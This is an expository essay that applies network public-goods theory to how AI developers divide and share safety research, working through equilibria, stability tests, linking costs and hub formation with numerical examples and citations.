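# How AI developers divide shared safety research: a network public-goods model and its limits

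## Safety research that other developers can use

Companies that build large AI models also research how to keep those models from causing harm. Much of this safety research is useful outside the company that paid for it. One developer's test for dangerous abilities can run on another developer's model, and a second team can use a technique for reading a model's internal workings without making it less useful to the first. A public good is one that everybody can use and nobody uses up. A local public good is one that its producer and the parties connected to that producer can use without using it up. Economists have a theory of such goods, with which they try to work out who produces them, how much they produce, and who relies on the work of others.

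A foundation with a fixed budget for safety research, choosing among several capable AI developers, might fund the one with the strongest team. Or it might fund one that does very little safety research, because it sees more room for improvement there. If that developer starts publishing good tests, others may use them and write fewer of their own, and the foundation could end up paying for work that would have happened anyway. The size of this effect depends on what developers gain from research, what it costs them, and how easily they can use each other's.

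### What one company can take from another

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes as standardised assessments of specific capabilities or tendencies. One popular benchmark measures how reliably a model completes software tasks that take human professionals seconds, minutes or hours. Another company can use nearly everything that goes into such a test, including the tasks, the scoring code, the account of how an attacker might misuse a model, and the write-up of what went wrong during testing. It cannot use the score, because results may depend substantially on the test setup and on how the developer has configured the system, including the tools and memory attached to the model (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). A clean result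 at one company is therefore weak evidence about another company's model, and each developer has to run the borrowed tests itself.

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model has learned in training and how that produces its behaviour, whereas an evaluation only observes the model's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, makes much the same distinction. A typical tool is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can name. Companies can easily share the method, the code and general findings about how models work. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks that reproduce key results, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind released what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the largest open set of interpretability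 tools so far. However, a trained autoencoder fits the internal activity of one model, so a developer with a different model has to train its own and work out what the new features mean.

Outsiders can run many evaluations on a developer's model through the same interface that customers use. But applying interpretability methods to the model requires access to its internals, which most leading developers don't share, so this work has to be done in-house or under a special arrangement.

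Interpretability research and evaluations can overlap. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could be a deeper kind of evaluation, because it might expose a faulty mechanism behind a correct answer or predict a failure before it occurs. Their argument depends on interpretability claims becoming falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To the extent that they are right, a developer with good interpretability research needs somewhat fewer evaluations, and a count that treats the two as unrelated will not reflect this.

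Companies may also hold back safety work that others could use. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort safety work by how closely it is tied to making models more capable. They class testing protocols and tools for auditing a model's behaviour as separable from capability work, but not alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI or evaluation frameworks that depend on sophisticated AI reasoning. They say better interpretability might improve oversight but also make riskier applications possible. Casper and Mindermann are more hopeful about sharing, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison probably works well for ordinary test suites but poorly for techniques that also help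 a company train a better model.

### The payoff and the stand-alone level

Galeotti and Goyal (2010), in *The Law of the Few*, built a model of people who can gather information themselves or pay to keep up a contact with someone who has it. With developers in place of people, the payoff of developer i is

payoffᵢ = f(xᵢ + yᵢ) − c·xᵢ − k·ℓᵢ

Here xᵢ is the research that developer i does itself, and yᵢ is the total research of all the developers linked to it. A link lets one developer use another's research. The function f gives the benefit from all the research a developer can use. The contribution cost c is the cost of doing one unit of research, the linking cost k is the cost of forming one link, and ℓᵢ is the number of links that developer i forms. The developer that forms a link decides on it alone and bears its whole cost (link sponsorship), but in the basic version both developers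 can then use each other's work. For AI developers, k must also include the engineers' time spent fitting a borrowed test suite or interpretability method to the company's own model.

The benefit f is increasing and concave, meaning that it rises with more research, but by less and less. This is plausible for safety testing, since the first hundred tests will usually catch more flaws than the next hundred. The formula also adds outside research to a developer's own, so a unit of one fully replaces a unit of the other. That is a strong assumption, and the share that outside research actually replaces has to be measured. Not all safety research is additive, either. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that need many contributions from "single best-shot" goods, where one breakthrough serves everyone, and they suggest that advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system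 meets its specification) may be of the second kind.

A developer with no links chooses x to make f(x) − c·x as large as it can. One more unit of research brings in f′(x), the slope of the benefit curve, and costs c. The developer keeps going while the slope exceeds c and stops where

f′(x) = c

Because f is concave, its slope only falls, so there is a single stopping point. This point is the stand-alone level, the amount of research a developer would do if it had no links.

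Now let f be the natural logarithm, ln, and let c = 1. The slope of ln(x) is 1/x, which equals c when x = 1, so a developer on its own would choose to do one unit of research. Its payoff would be ln(1) − 1 = −1, compared with about −1.19 for half a unit and −1.31 for two units. The minus signs don't matter, because adding a constant to every payoff would remove them without changing any decision. Galeotti and Goyal assume that f(0) = 0, whereas ln(x) falls without limit as x approaches zero. This difference doesn't affect the calculation, because a developer always wants access to some research under their assumptions too.

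### Two developers and one link

Suppose developers A and B already have a link, and leave its cost aside for a moment. Each wants access to one unit in total. If B does 0.3, A does 0.7; if B does one unit or more, A does nothing. This rule, which gives a developer's best choice for every choice of the other, is its best reply:

x_A = max(0, 1 − x_B)

Economists call two parties' efforts strategic substitutes when each party's best reply is to do less as the other does more. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) uses the same rule for local public goods in general. Each party's best reply is the amount it would provide alone minus what its neighbours provide, and never less than zero. Free riding means using others' work and doing less, or none, oneself. A can free ride here without any bad faith, because doing less is its best reply.

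In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. With the link in place, every division of one unit between A and B is an equilibrium. Possible outcomes can be compared by their welfare, which is the sum of the developers' payoffs.

| Outcome | Research by A | Research by B | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
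| Link, A does all the work | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Link, equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Link, highest possible welfare | 1 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.61 |

The link halves the total amount of research, from two units to one, but raises welfare because it eliminates duplicate work. Each developer still has access to one unit, so neither company's models are any less safe than before. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, found that a new link has the same two effects in larger networks. It widens access to the good and weakens the incentive to contribute.

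The total still falls short of two units, where welfare is highest. At two units, a further unit would be worth 0.5 to A and 0.5 to B, exactly its cost. But the developer that pays for it counts only its own 0.5, so two units is not an equilibrium. The shortfall is larger for the public than the table suggests, because welfare here covers only developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in preventing them. A charitable funder presumably cares most about these third parties.

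The foundation's problem arises even with two developers. Suppose A does one unit of research and B does none, and the foundation then pays B to do half a unit. A's best response is to cut its own research to half a unit. Both developers still have access to one unit in total, and the grant has in effect covered part of A's research costs.

Now suppose that forming a link has a cost k again. If A does the full unit of research, B can link to A at cost k or do the research itself at cost 1, so it prefers the link whenever k is below 1. B links to A to free ride, and *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation* (Kinateder and Merlino, 2022) describes the same purpose for links in its own version of the model.

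The equal split is more fragile than it appears in the table, because the payoff formula leaves out the start-up costs of a research team. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives fixed, upfront costs as a reason to expect too little exploratory safety research. If having a team at all adds a fixed cost of more than about 0.19, A will leave an equal split because it does better relying on B's half unit alone. B then increases its own research to a full unit.

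### The claim to test

In Galeotti and Goyal's model, a few players do all the work, and everyone else links to them and does none. Applied to AI, this would make a few developers hubs, whose safety research others link to, and the rest adopters, which link to a hub and use its research. This division can arise even when the players are identical, and if they differ, a slight cost advantage is enough to determine which of them becomes the hub. The result is more specific than the common claim that free riding holds back AI safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, lists the incentive to free-ride on others' safety investments among the barriers to collective action. Such claims imply that there will be too little research overall but leave open who will do it.

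The evidence that prompted the model came from consumers, voters and internet users. One early study that Galeotti and Goyal cite identified 20 percent of a sample of 4,000 people as the primary source of information for the rest. On an online forum for the programming language Java, 55 percent of users only asked questions and about 13 percent only answered them. People in these settings lose little by sharing what they know, and the model likewise assumes that no player has a reason to refuse access and that nobody charges for information. Galeotti and Goyal defend the first assumption for informal talk between consumers and concede that the second is strong. Both are harder to defend for AI developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) observes that, whatever their public statements about safety, these developers are private companies with an incentive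 to beat competitors and gain market share.

A first look at the industry does not support the claim either. Axios reported in September 2026 that every frontier lab now has a team working out what its own AI is doing, so they all put some effort into this research. But a team may spend most of its time applying other people's methods to its employer's model, as an adopter would. Only a measure of research output can distinguish such a team from one that develops new methods.

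### Global public goods and access through links

Writers on AI governance often call safety a global public good. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together scientists from China and the West, issued a statement asking for safety to be recognized as one. The term applies most naturally to an outcome. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is low, everyone benefits, and no country can keep another from benefiting, much as with a stable climate. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish this outcome from the tools that help bring it about, which may be excludable, meaning their owner can keep others from using them. Economists call an excludable tool a club good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others. Academic journals are one example.

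Safety research inside a company looks more like a club good than a public good like the climate. Blomquist and colleagues think that knowledge eventually gets out, and that advances in interpretability influence practice across the field even where intellectual property restricts them for a time. That may well be right over ten years. But over the one or two years of a typical grant, a developer that wants to use another's research usually has to do something to get it, and even a freely published method takes staff time to implement.

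If safety research were a global public good, every developer would have access to it automatically. Ten developers with the logarithmic benefit would still produce only one unit in total, although ten units would maximise their combined welfare, and any division of that one unit would be an equilibrium. When access costs k, linking to a developer that does very little research is not worthwhile, so divisions that spread the research thinly across developers are no longer equilibria. The funder can also pay for the link without changing who does the research, an option that does not exist for a global public good.

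## Solving the model when the sharing network is fixed

In the simplest version of the model, the links between developers are fixed and cost nothing to keep, so each developer chooses only how much research to do. Bramoullé and Kranton solved this version in a 2007 paper, and Galeotti and Goyal later let the players choose their links as well. Everything else here is the same as in the two-developer example, with a logarithmic benefit and a stand-alone level of one unit.

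### From a drawing of the network to its equilibria

A maximal independent set is a group of developers in which no two members are linked and every developer outside the group is linked to at least one member. Each such set gives an equilibrium in which the members are specialists who each do one unit of research and everyone else does none.

Suppose four developers are in a row, A–B–C–D, each linked only to its immediate neighbours. The maximal independent sets are {A, C}, {B, D} and {A, D}. B and C cannot both belong to one because they are linked, and A alone is not enough because neither C nor D could use its work.

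The short proof in *Multiple Public Goods in Networks* (Kundu and Pandey, 2021) uses two facts about any equilibrium. Every developer has access to at least one unit, because a developer with less would gain by doing more research. A developer that does any research itself has access to exactly one unit, because with more than that it would gain by doing less.

If each member of a maximal independent set does one unit and nobody else does any, the result is an equilibrium. A member gets nothing from its neighbours, so its best reply is a full unit. A non-member already has at least one unit from a neighbour, so its best reply is zero. Conversely, in any equilibrium where every developer does either one unit or nothing, the developers that work form a maximal independent set. Two developers that work cannot be linked, because each would then have access to two units. A developer that does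 nothing must be linked to one that works, because otherwise it would have no research.

Such a set always exists. We can build one by starting with any developer and adding developers that have no link to anyone already in the group, until none are left to add. So every network has at least one equilibrium in which some developers do all the research and the rest free ride.

*Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* (Pandit and Kulkarni, 2016) gives Bramoullé and Kranton's names for the types of equilibrium. An equilibrium is specialized if every developer does either its full stand-alone level or nothing, distributed if every developer does some research, and hybrid if it is neither. The equal split between two developers is distributed. The row of four has hybrid equilibria in which A does one unit, B does none, and C and D share one unit in any proportion.

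Distributed equilibria are easy to rule out in many networks. Suppose that D's only link is to C, and that C is also linked to B. If C and D both do some research, they must do exactly one unit between them. That is all C wants, so B must do none. Pandit and Kulkarni prove this more generally: if any developer has only one link, some developer does no research, except in the case of an isolated pair.

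These results assume that links work in both directions. But when one AI developer publishes a test suite and another runs it, the first may get nothing back. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) covers such one-way links by replacing maximal independent sets with kernels. In a kernel, no member uses another member's research, and every developer outside the kernel uses the research of at least one member. Some networks have no kernel, and therefore no specialized equilibrium. For example, if A uses B's research, B uses C's and C uses A's, then in the only equilibrium each developer does half a unit of research.

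### Which equilibria survive a small change

Research plans often change slightly, for example when a team loses a researcher or a developer writes a few tests it could have borrowed. An equilibrium is stable if, after a small enough change of this kind, the developers' best replies lead back to it. Bramoullé and Kranton's test for stability is that the equilibrium must be specialized and every non-contributor must be linked to at least two specialists.

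When the network is a star, with one developer at the centre and four outer developers linked only to the centre, the model has two equilibria. In one, the centre does one unit of research and the outer developers do none. In the other, each outer developer does one unit and the centre does none.

The equilibrium where the centre does the research fails the test, because each outer developer relies on one specialist. Suppose one outer developer does 0.01 units of research. The centre cuts its own to 0.99, so all four outer developers want to do 0.01 to make up the shortfall. The centre then receives 0.04 from them and cuts to 0.96. The outer developers each go up to 0.04, the centre drops to 0.84, and after a few more rounds the centre has stopped and the outer four do a full unit each.

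That second equilibrium passes the stability test. The centre has access to four units and wants only one, so if an outer developer drops to 0.9, the centre does not react and the outer developer goes back to 1. Kundu and Pandey explain the general rule the same way. A free rider with two specialists to draw on has research to spare, so a small shortfall does not spread.

The stable outcome is worse for the developers as a group. Total welfare is −1 when the centre works and about −2.61 when the outer four work, since each of the four then has a payoff of −1 and the centre has ln 4, or about 1.39. The outer developers all do the same work, and none of them can use the others' results.

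The test is probably too strict for AI developers, because it assumes that an outer developer will respond to a tiny shortfall with a tiny amount of research. Even a small start-up cost for a research team would exceed the gain from closing a gap of 0.01, so the chain of reactions would stop at its first step and the centre would keep doing the research.

The test also has a technical gap. When two linked developers divide their one unit between them, it counts no division as stable, because after a small change they settle on a slightly different division and have no reason to return to the old one. The row of four fails the test for a similar reason. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, showed that this is normal. They checked every connected network of four to ten players and found unbroken ranges of equilibria in at least 67 percent of those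 with four players and 99.5 percent of those with ten.

Their revised test applies to a whole range of equilibria. The range is stable if play returns to some point in it after a small change. To pass the test, the range must contain at least one specialized equilibrium. In every such equilibrium, each specialist and the non-contributors that have no other specialist to rely on must all be linked to one another. For an equilibrium that stands alone, the revised test gives the same result as the old one.

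Two linked developers now pass, and so does the row of four, where all the equilibria belong to one connected range. The star with a working centre still fails because the four outer developers are not linked to each other. If they were, an outer developer that did 0.01 would supply the other three as well as the centre. The centre would cut to 0.99, everyone would still have one unit, and no developer would adjust further. A hub's position is therefore more secure if its adopters also share with each other, although small changes could then gradually shift the work from one developer to another.

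Bervoets and Faure also proved that every network has at least one stable range, whereas many have no stable outcome under the original test.

### When a new link lowers welfare

Between two developers, a link saved a unit of duplicate work and raised welfare. In a larger network, a new link can instead add duplicate work and lower welfare. Suppose there are two hubs with three adopters each, and each hub does one unit of work while its adopters do none. Each hub's payoff is −1 and each adopter's is ln 1 = 0, so total welfare is −2.

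If the two hubs are connected, each has access to two units, one more than it wants, so at least one will cut back. They can't settle on half a unit each, because every adopter would then add half a unit of its own. Each hub would get 1.5 units from its adopters alone, and both hubs would stop working. In the best equilibrium, one hub keeps working and the other stops. The three adopters of the hub that stopped lose their only source, so each does a unit itself. Four developers now work, at a payoff of −1 each, and the idle hub has access to all four units. Welfare is ln 4 − 4, or about −2.61.

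The table gives all the equilibria, counting mirror images once.

| Who does the research | Total research | Welfare without the link | Welfare with the link | Passes the stability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hubs | 2 | −2 | not an equilibrium | No |
| One hub and the other hub's adopters | 4 | −2.90 | −2.61 | No |
| All six adopters | 6 | −3.80 | −3.80 | Yes |

The loss comes from comparing the best equilibrium before the link with the best one after it. If one hub had already stopped working, the new link would raise welfare from −2.90 to −2.61, because the idle hub could also use the other hub's research. If all six adopters were doing the work, the link would make no difference. Under either stability test, only this last equilibrium survives, with or without the link. So a funder considering paying to connect two strong safety teams needs to know who is doing the research now,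 which a map of the links doesn't show.

The fall from −2 to −2.61 is also a loss only to the developers, who are worse off because three of them repeat the same work. Total research doubles from two units to four, one developer gains access to three more units, and nobody has access to less than before. Third parties who would be harmed by an unsafe model might be slightly better off.

Bramoullé and Kranton concluded that welfare can be higher when a network has gaps. Manso and Pourbabaee (2022), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, reached a related result with a different model, in which people choose between trying new ideas and watching others try them. More connections spread knowledge faster but can also reduce experimentation, and under some conditions welfare falls.

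### Many equilibria and the lowest eigenvalue

The star has one equilibrium where only the centre works and another where everyone except the centre works. Someone who knew the network but predicted the wrong equilibrium would be wrong about every developer. The number of equilibria can grow quickly with the size of the network. Ten developers in five separate linked pairs have 32 specialized equilibria, because either member of each pair can be the one who works. A computer can list them all, since ten developers form only 1,024 possible groups, but nothing in the model determines which equilibrium the developers will reach.

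Requiring stability narrows the choice of equilibrium somewhat. Bervoets and Faure found a single stable range in about 68 percent of networks with ten players, but they gave every possible network shape equal weight, and real sharing networks may not be typical. Equilibria can also be ranked by welfare. Pandit and Kulkarni showed that if research beyond the stand-alone level is still worth nearly what it costs, the best equilibrium is close to the one whose specialists have the most links in total. If further research is worth almost nothing and the network has no closed loops, the best equilibrium is close to the one with the fewest specialists. These results help in choosing a target, but developers acting separately have no reason to arrive there.

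Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, made more progress by dropping the assumption that outside research fully replaces a developer's own. Let θ be the substitution rate, the share of another developer's research that replaces one's own. The best reply becomes

xᵢ = max(0, 1 − θ·yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the total research of developer i's neighbours. If θ is small enough, there is only one equilibrium, and how small it must be depends on a single number, the network's lowest eigenvalue.

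The lowest eigenvalue measures how strongly a network sends changes back to the developers that made them. If the centre of the four-pointed star raises its research by 2 and each outer developer lowers its own by 1, the research of the centre's neighbours falls by 4 in total, and that of each outer developer's only neighbour rises by 2. Every developer's neighbours therefore move in the opposite direction by twice its own change. No other pattern of changes in this network gives a larger factor, so the lowest eigenvalue is −2.

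When the developers respond, they replace only the share θ of what they have lost or gained, so the original change comes back multiplied by 2θ. If that is less than one, the disturbance fades. In general, with λ for the lowest eigenvalue, there is exactly one equilibrium whenever

|λ| < 1/θ

and that equilibrium is stable. If |λ| is greater than 1/θ, there may be several equilibria, and in every stable one at least one developer does nothing.

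For the row of four, the condition holds when θ is below about 0.618. At θ = 0.5, the two end developers do 0.8 units each and the two in the middle do 0.4 each, so no developer specializes or stops contributing. A substitution rate of this size could explain why every frontier lab has an interpretability team, even if they all free ride to some extent.

The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. Bramoullé and colleagues compared two networks of six players in which everyone has three links. In the first, the players form two sides of three, and each player is linked to everyone on the other side and nobody on their own. Its lowest eigenvalue is −3. In the second, the players form two trios, and each player is linked to the other two in their trio and to one partner in the other trio. Its lowest eigenvalue is −2. When θ = 0.4, 1/θ is 2.5, and all six players in the second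 network do about 0.45 units each. In the first network, the only stable outcomes have each player on one side doing a full unit and the other side doing nothing.

In the most connected network, every developer can use every other developer's research, which is roughly the case when everyone publishes. The lowest eigenvalue is then −1 regardless of the number of developers, so there is a single equilibrium for any θ below one. With θ = 0.9, five developers would each do about 0.22 units of research. If a few hubs do all the research in such an industry, this version of the model can't explain why.

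For the star, the eigenvalue condition guarantees a single equilibrium when θ is below 0.5, but Bramoullé and colleagues calculated the equilibria directly and found only one for every θ below 1. From θ = 0.25 upwards, the outer developers do all the research. At θ = 0.9, an outer developer that relies on the centre still wants to do 0.1 units itself. With four outer developers doing this, the centre cuts its research to 0.64 units, the outer developers respond by doing more, and the centre ends up doing none. As long as nobody can add or drop a link, the equilibrium in which the central developer supplies everyone exists only if substitution is perfect.

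Bramoullé and colleagues apply their model to corporate research and development, but they note that it suits small firms with little market power, because in the model, a firm loses nothing when a connected firm gains new technology. Large AI developers compete directly, so the best replies and the eigenvalue condition would need a correction for rivalry.

### If developers negotiate

So far, each developer has chosen its research alone and ignored what others gain from it. Elliott and Golub (2019), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, study what the parties could agree on if they bargained over their contributions. They look for Pareto efficient outcomes, where no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

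For each pair of developers, they divide what one gains from a little more research by the other by what a little more research of its own would cost it, net of its own benefit. Take two linked developers with X units between them. Another unit by B is worth 1/X to A. Another unit by A costs A 1 and brings it 1/X, for a net cost of 1 − 1/X. The ratio is

(1/X) / (1 − 1/X) = 1/(X − 1)

At X = 1.5 the ratio is 2. If both developers do slightly more, each gets back twice what it puts in, so both would gain from an agreement to do more. At X = 3 the ratio is one half, and both would gain by doing less. The ratio is 1 at X = 2, the total that gave the highest welfare in the two-developer example, whereas developers choosing alone stop at X = 1. For larger groups, Elliott and Golub put the ratios for all pairs in a matrix. An outcome in which everyone contributes is efficient if and only if the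 largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1.

Many outcomes can be efficient, and they differ in how much each party contributes. Elliott and Golub concentrate on the Lindahl outcome, in which each party in effect buys the others' contributions at a personal price. Each party's contribution then equals the sum of the others' contributions, weighted by its own ratios. For two identical developers, this means one unit each. No developer specializes, because one that benefits from the others' work has to contribute work of its own in return.

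The same table shows who has to take part in the negotiations. A developer is essential if no agreement without it could benefit everyone who remains. In the star, the central developer is essential because the outer developers can't use each other's research and so have nothing to trade. The central developer does no research in the stable equilibrium, so a funder that looked only at current output would leave it out.

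Elliott and Golub regard separate choices as the right benchmark when there is little scope for repeated dealings or commitment, and they cite research consortia as an example of institutions that make commitment easier. AI developers deal with each other repeatedly, which favours bargaining. But each would have to trust the others to do the research they had promised, and competitors can't see much of that research.

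## Solving the model when developers pay for links

In Galeotti and Goyal's full model, the network is no longer fixed, and each developer chooses its research and its links at the same time. As before, the developer that forms a link pays k, and the contribution cost c and the stand-alone level are both 1.

Many equilibria of the fixed network disappear once developers have to pay for links. In the star with four outer developers, the stable outcome had each outer developer doing one unit while the centre did nothing. Nobody would pay for that network when k is below 1. The centre wants only one unit, so it would pay for at most one link, and any outer developer could save money by replacing its own unit with a link to another outer developer.

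### Why a core and a periphery form

No developer does more than its stand-alone level, so a link can save its sponsor at most the cost of that level, which is 1 here. If a link costs more than that (k > 1), nobody forms one and every developer does one unit.

If k is below 1, links do form. Galeotti and Goyal concentrate on strict equilibria, in which any developer that changed its own choice would be worse off. Suppose that A pays for a link to B. Without the link, A could do the same x_B units itself at a cost of c·x_B. It keeps the link only if this cost is more than k, so

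x_B > k/c

If it is worthwhile for A to pay for a link to B, it is worthwhile for other developers too. A developer that does at least as much research as B but has no link to B could form one, cut its own research by x_B and be better off. The proof for smaller contributors is longer but has the same result, so all the developers that do research must be linked to one another. Each of them therefore has access to all the research. Since a developer that does any research has access to exactly one unit, the total must be one unit. A developer that does none needs that whole unit from others, and it can only get it by linking to every developer that does research.

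This is a core-periphery network. The hubs form the core, do all the research and share it with one another. The adopters form the periphery and link to every hub but not to each other.

A core-periphery shape alone is weak evidence that developers are free riding. *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues, 2026) models players who pay for links only to become more central. Every equilibrium of that game is also core-periphery, because a link to a well-connected player brings many short connections at once. To tell the two explanations apart, an observer would need to know who does the research as well as who links to whom.

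### How many hubs there can be

Every adopter pays for a link to every hub, so each hub must do more than k/c units. The hubs together do only one stand-alone level. As long as there is at least one adopter, this gives

number of hubs < c × (stand-alone level) / k

With k = 0.3, the right-hand side is 3.33, so there can be one, two or three hubs. A fourth would lower the average to 0.25 units, and an adopter would rather do 0.25 units itself than pay 0.3 for a link. With k = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.67, so there can be only one hub.

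This formula does not include the number of developers, so the share that does research shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With k = 0.3, for example, a thousand developers can have at most three hubs. Galeotti and Goyal call this pattern the law of the few. It is less striking in an industry of ten developers, where three hubs would be almost a third of the total. For AI, the ratio of the linking cost to the cost of the stand-alone level probably matters more than the result for very large groups.

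The table shows the possible outcomes for ten identical developers with a logarithmic benefit, when the hubs share the work equally.

| Linking cost | Hubs | Research per hub | Links | Payoff of an adopter | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −0.3 | −3.7 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 17 | −0.6 | −6.1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.33 | 24 | −0.9 | −8.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Above 1 | None | – | 0 | – | −10 |

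A higher linking cost lowers the maximum number of hubs, and with fewer hubs each one does more research. But a low linking cost does not guarantee several hubs, since a single hub is an equilibrium whenever the linking cost k is below 1. Extra hubs add linking costs but no research, so welfare falls from −3.7 to −8.2 as the number of hubs goes from one to three.

When there is only one hub, it does worse than an adopter, with a payoff of −1 against −0.3. When there are three hubs that each pay for one link, a hub does better than an adopter, with a payoff of about −0.63 against −0.9.

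Even the best equilibrium has too little research. Galeotti and Goyal show that, unless links are very expensive, welfare is highest in a star whose hub does the amount of research that is best for all developers combined, ten units in this example. Such a star is better than no links when k is below about 2.56, but developers stop paying for links once k exceeds 1. Between these two values, they form no links even though links would make them better off as a group.

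### Which developer becomes the hub

If the developers are identical, any of them can be the hub, but a small cost advantage is enough to determine which one is. If A can do a unit of research for 0.9 while everyone else pays 1, A's stand-alone level is 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units. The others never supply more than one unit between them, so A must do some research itself.

If B were also a hub, A and B would both have access to all the research. A developer that does research always has access to exactly the amount it wants, but A wants 1.11 units and B wants 1, so the same total cannot satisfy both. A is therefore the only hub, even if k is low enough to allow three hubs among identical developers. Galeotti and Goyal get the same result when one player values research slightly more than the rest.

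This equilibrium has two versions. In one, A does 1.11 units and the others do nothing. In the other, with ten developers, A does about 0.99 units and the other nine do about 0.014 each, so a hub's adopters may do a little research of their own.

A strict equilibrium can still be unstable, because a little research by the adopters can set off the same chain of reactions as in the fixed star. Here the chain has a limit, because adopters would drop their links once the hub did less than k/c. What would happen next depends on the order in which developers revise their plans. Kinateder and Merlino (2021, *Games*) studied this question by having players revise their choices one after another with some randomness, and found that play settles into a single long-run probability distribution over the possible outcomes.

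The sharp division of labour also depends on a constant cost per unit of research. Galeotti and Goyal tried a version in which each further unit costs more, so that it is cheaper to spread the work, and in which research can travel along a chain of links. With four players and k = 0.1, the hub does 0.42 units and each of the others does 0.32. With six players, the figures are 0.36 and 0.26. In these examples the hub's lead equals k, and the others' research falls towards zero only in very large groups. If AI developers face rising costs, perhaps because good researchers are scarce, a small industry could have a hub that does only slightly more than each of the others.

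### Developers that pass on other people's research

Galeotti and Goyal also let research travel beyond direct links, over any distance and without losing value. The total is still one unit, but the network now needs only enough links to connect everyone. Each link must give its sponsor at least k/c units that the sponsor could not get by another route.

A player can now be central without doing any research. Galeotti and Goyal call such a player a connector. An example would be a developer that maintained a library of other companies' tests but wrote none itself.

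If the connector pays for links to the developers that do the research, a high linking cost k again means that few developers do it. Two developers that do half a unit each are worth linking to only if k is below 0.5. If the developers that do the research pay to link to the connector instead, a higher k means that more of them are needed. When m developers do 1/m units each, each receives (m − 1)/m units through its link, which must be at least k. Two developers are enough when k = 0.3, but at least three are needed when k = 0.6.

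Small differences between players also determine who takes this role. If one player has the lowest research cost and another is the cheapest to link to, the second becomes a pure connector. It links to the first, who does all the research, and everyone else links to the connector. A funder looking only at links could easily mistake the connector for the source of the research.

### When developers differ in cost or in how much they value research

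*Public Goods in Endogenous Networks* (Kinateder and Merlino, 2017) allows every player to be different. In a fixed network, only a player's stand-alone level matters, not whether it is high because research is cheap for that player or because the player values it more. When players pay for links, the reason also matters because it affects who gains most from a link.

When developers differ in how much research costs them, those with high costs save the most from a link and so are the most eager to form one. Developers with lower costs do more research, but they may have no links with one another. The developers that do research form layers, and each is linked to everyone in the other layers but to nobody in its own. Kinateder and Merlino compare this to farming, where inexperienced farmers learn from experienced ones, but experienced farmers do not learn from each other.

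If developers differ in how much they value research, those that value it most also gain most from a link, and they form a core. The others link to some or all of the core members, and those that value research least may have no links. The links are nested, meaning that a developer with fewer links is connected only to developers whose research those with more links can also use.

The table gives one example of each kind from Kinateder and Merlino, listing eight players from the highest stand-alone level to the lowest. The two examples use different benefit functions and linking costs, so amounts of research can be compared only within each example.

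| Player | Costs differ: cost per unit | Research | Links | Values differ: stand-alone level | Research | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 7 | 9.50 | 2.30 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 5 | 8.55 | 2.26 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 1 | 7.90 | 2.16 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.831 | 0.61 | 1 | 7.35 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0 | 2 | 7.30 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.841 | 0 | 2 | 5.21 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.842 | 0 | 2 | 3.25 | 0.95 | 1 |
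| 8 | 0.90 | 0 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |

Where costs differ, players 5 to 8 do no research and have two links each, while players 3 and 4 do 0.61 units each and have only one link, so a better producer does not necessarily have more links. Where values differ, player 8 cares least about research but does twice as much as player 4, because a link is not worth its price to player 8. Kinateder and Merlino warn against treating a player's number of links as a sign of how good or important that player is. The same caution applies to a funder who judges developers by how many other companies use their tests and tools.

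A star around the player with the highest stand-alone level is an equilibrium in both cases if links are cheap enough. The law of the few also holds in a weaker form. Many connected players may do a tiny amount of research, but the share that does more than that goes to zero as the group grows.

Developers may also differ in their budgets. *Free Riding in Networks* (Kinateder and Merlino, 2021) gives each player a limited budget to divide among research, links and private spending. Large contributors still link to each other, and the other players link to them, but a poorer player can contribute more than a richer one if links are expensive enough. Developers may also want different kinds of research, which Allmis and Merlino (2023) study in *Homophily and Specialization in Networks*.

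### Links of variable strength

A developer can adopt part of another company's test suite. In their 2022 article, Kinateder and Merlino let players choose the strength of each link, from 0 to 1. A link of strength 0.4 costs 0.4k and gives access to 40 percent of the other player's research. Players differ in how much they value research.

This change makes the predictions clearer. Each unit of research a player gets from a hub costs no more than doing it alone, so players do their own research only after linking at full strength to every hub. Only players with the highest stand-alone level can be hubs, and their number is still at most that level times c/k. If one player values research more than everyone else, it must be the only hub. Players that value research more also do at least as much of it as players that value it less, and have at least as much total link strength, so the anomalies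 in the table disappear.

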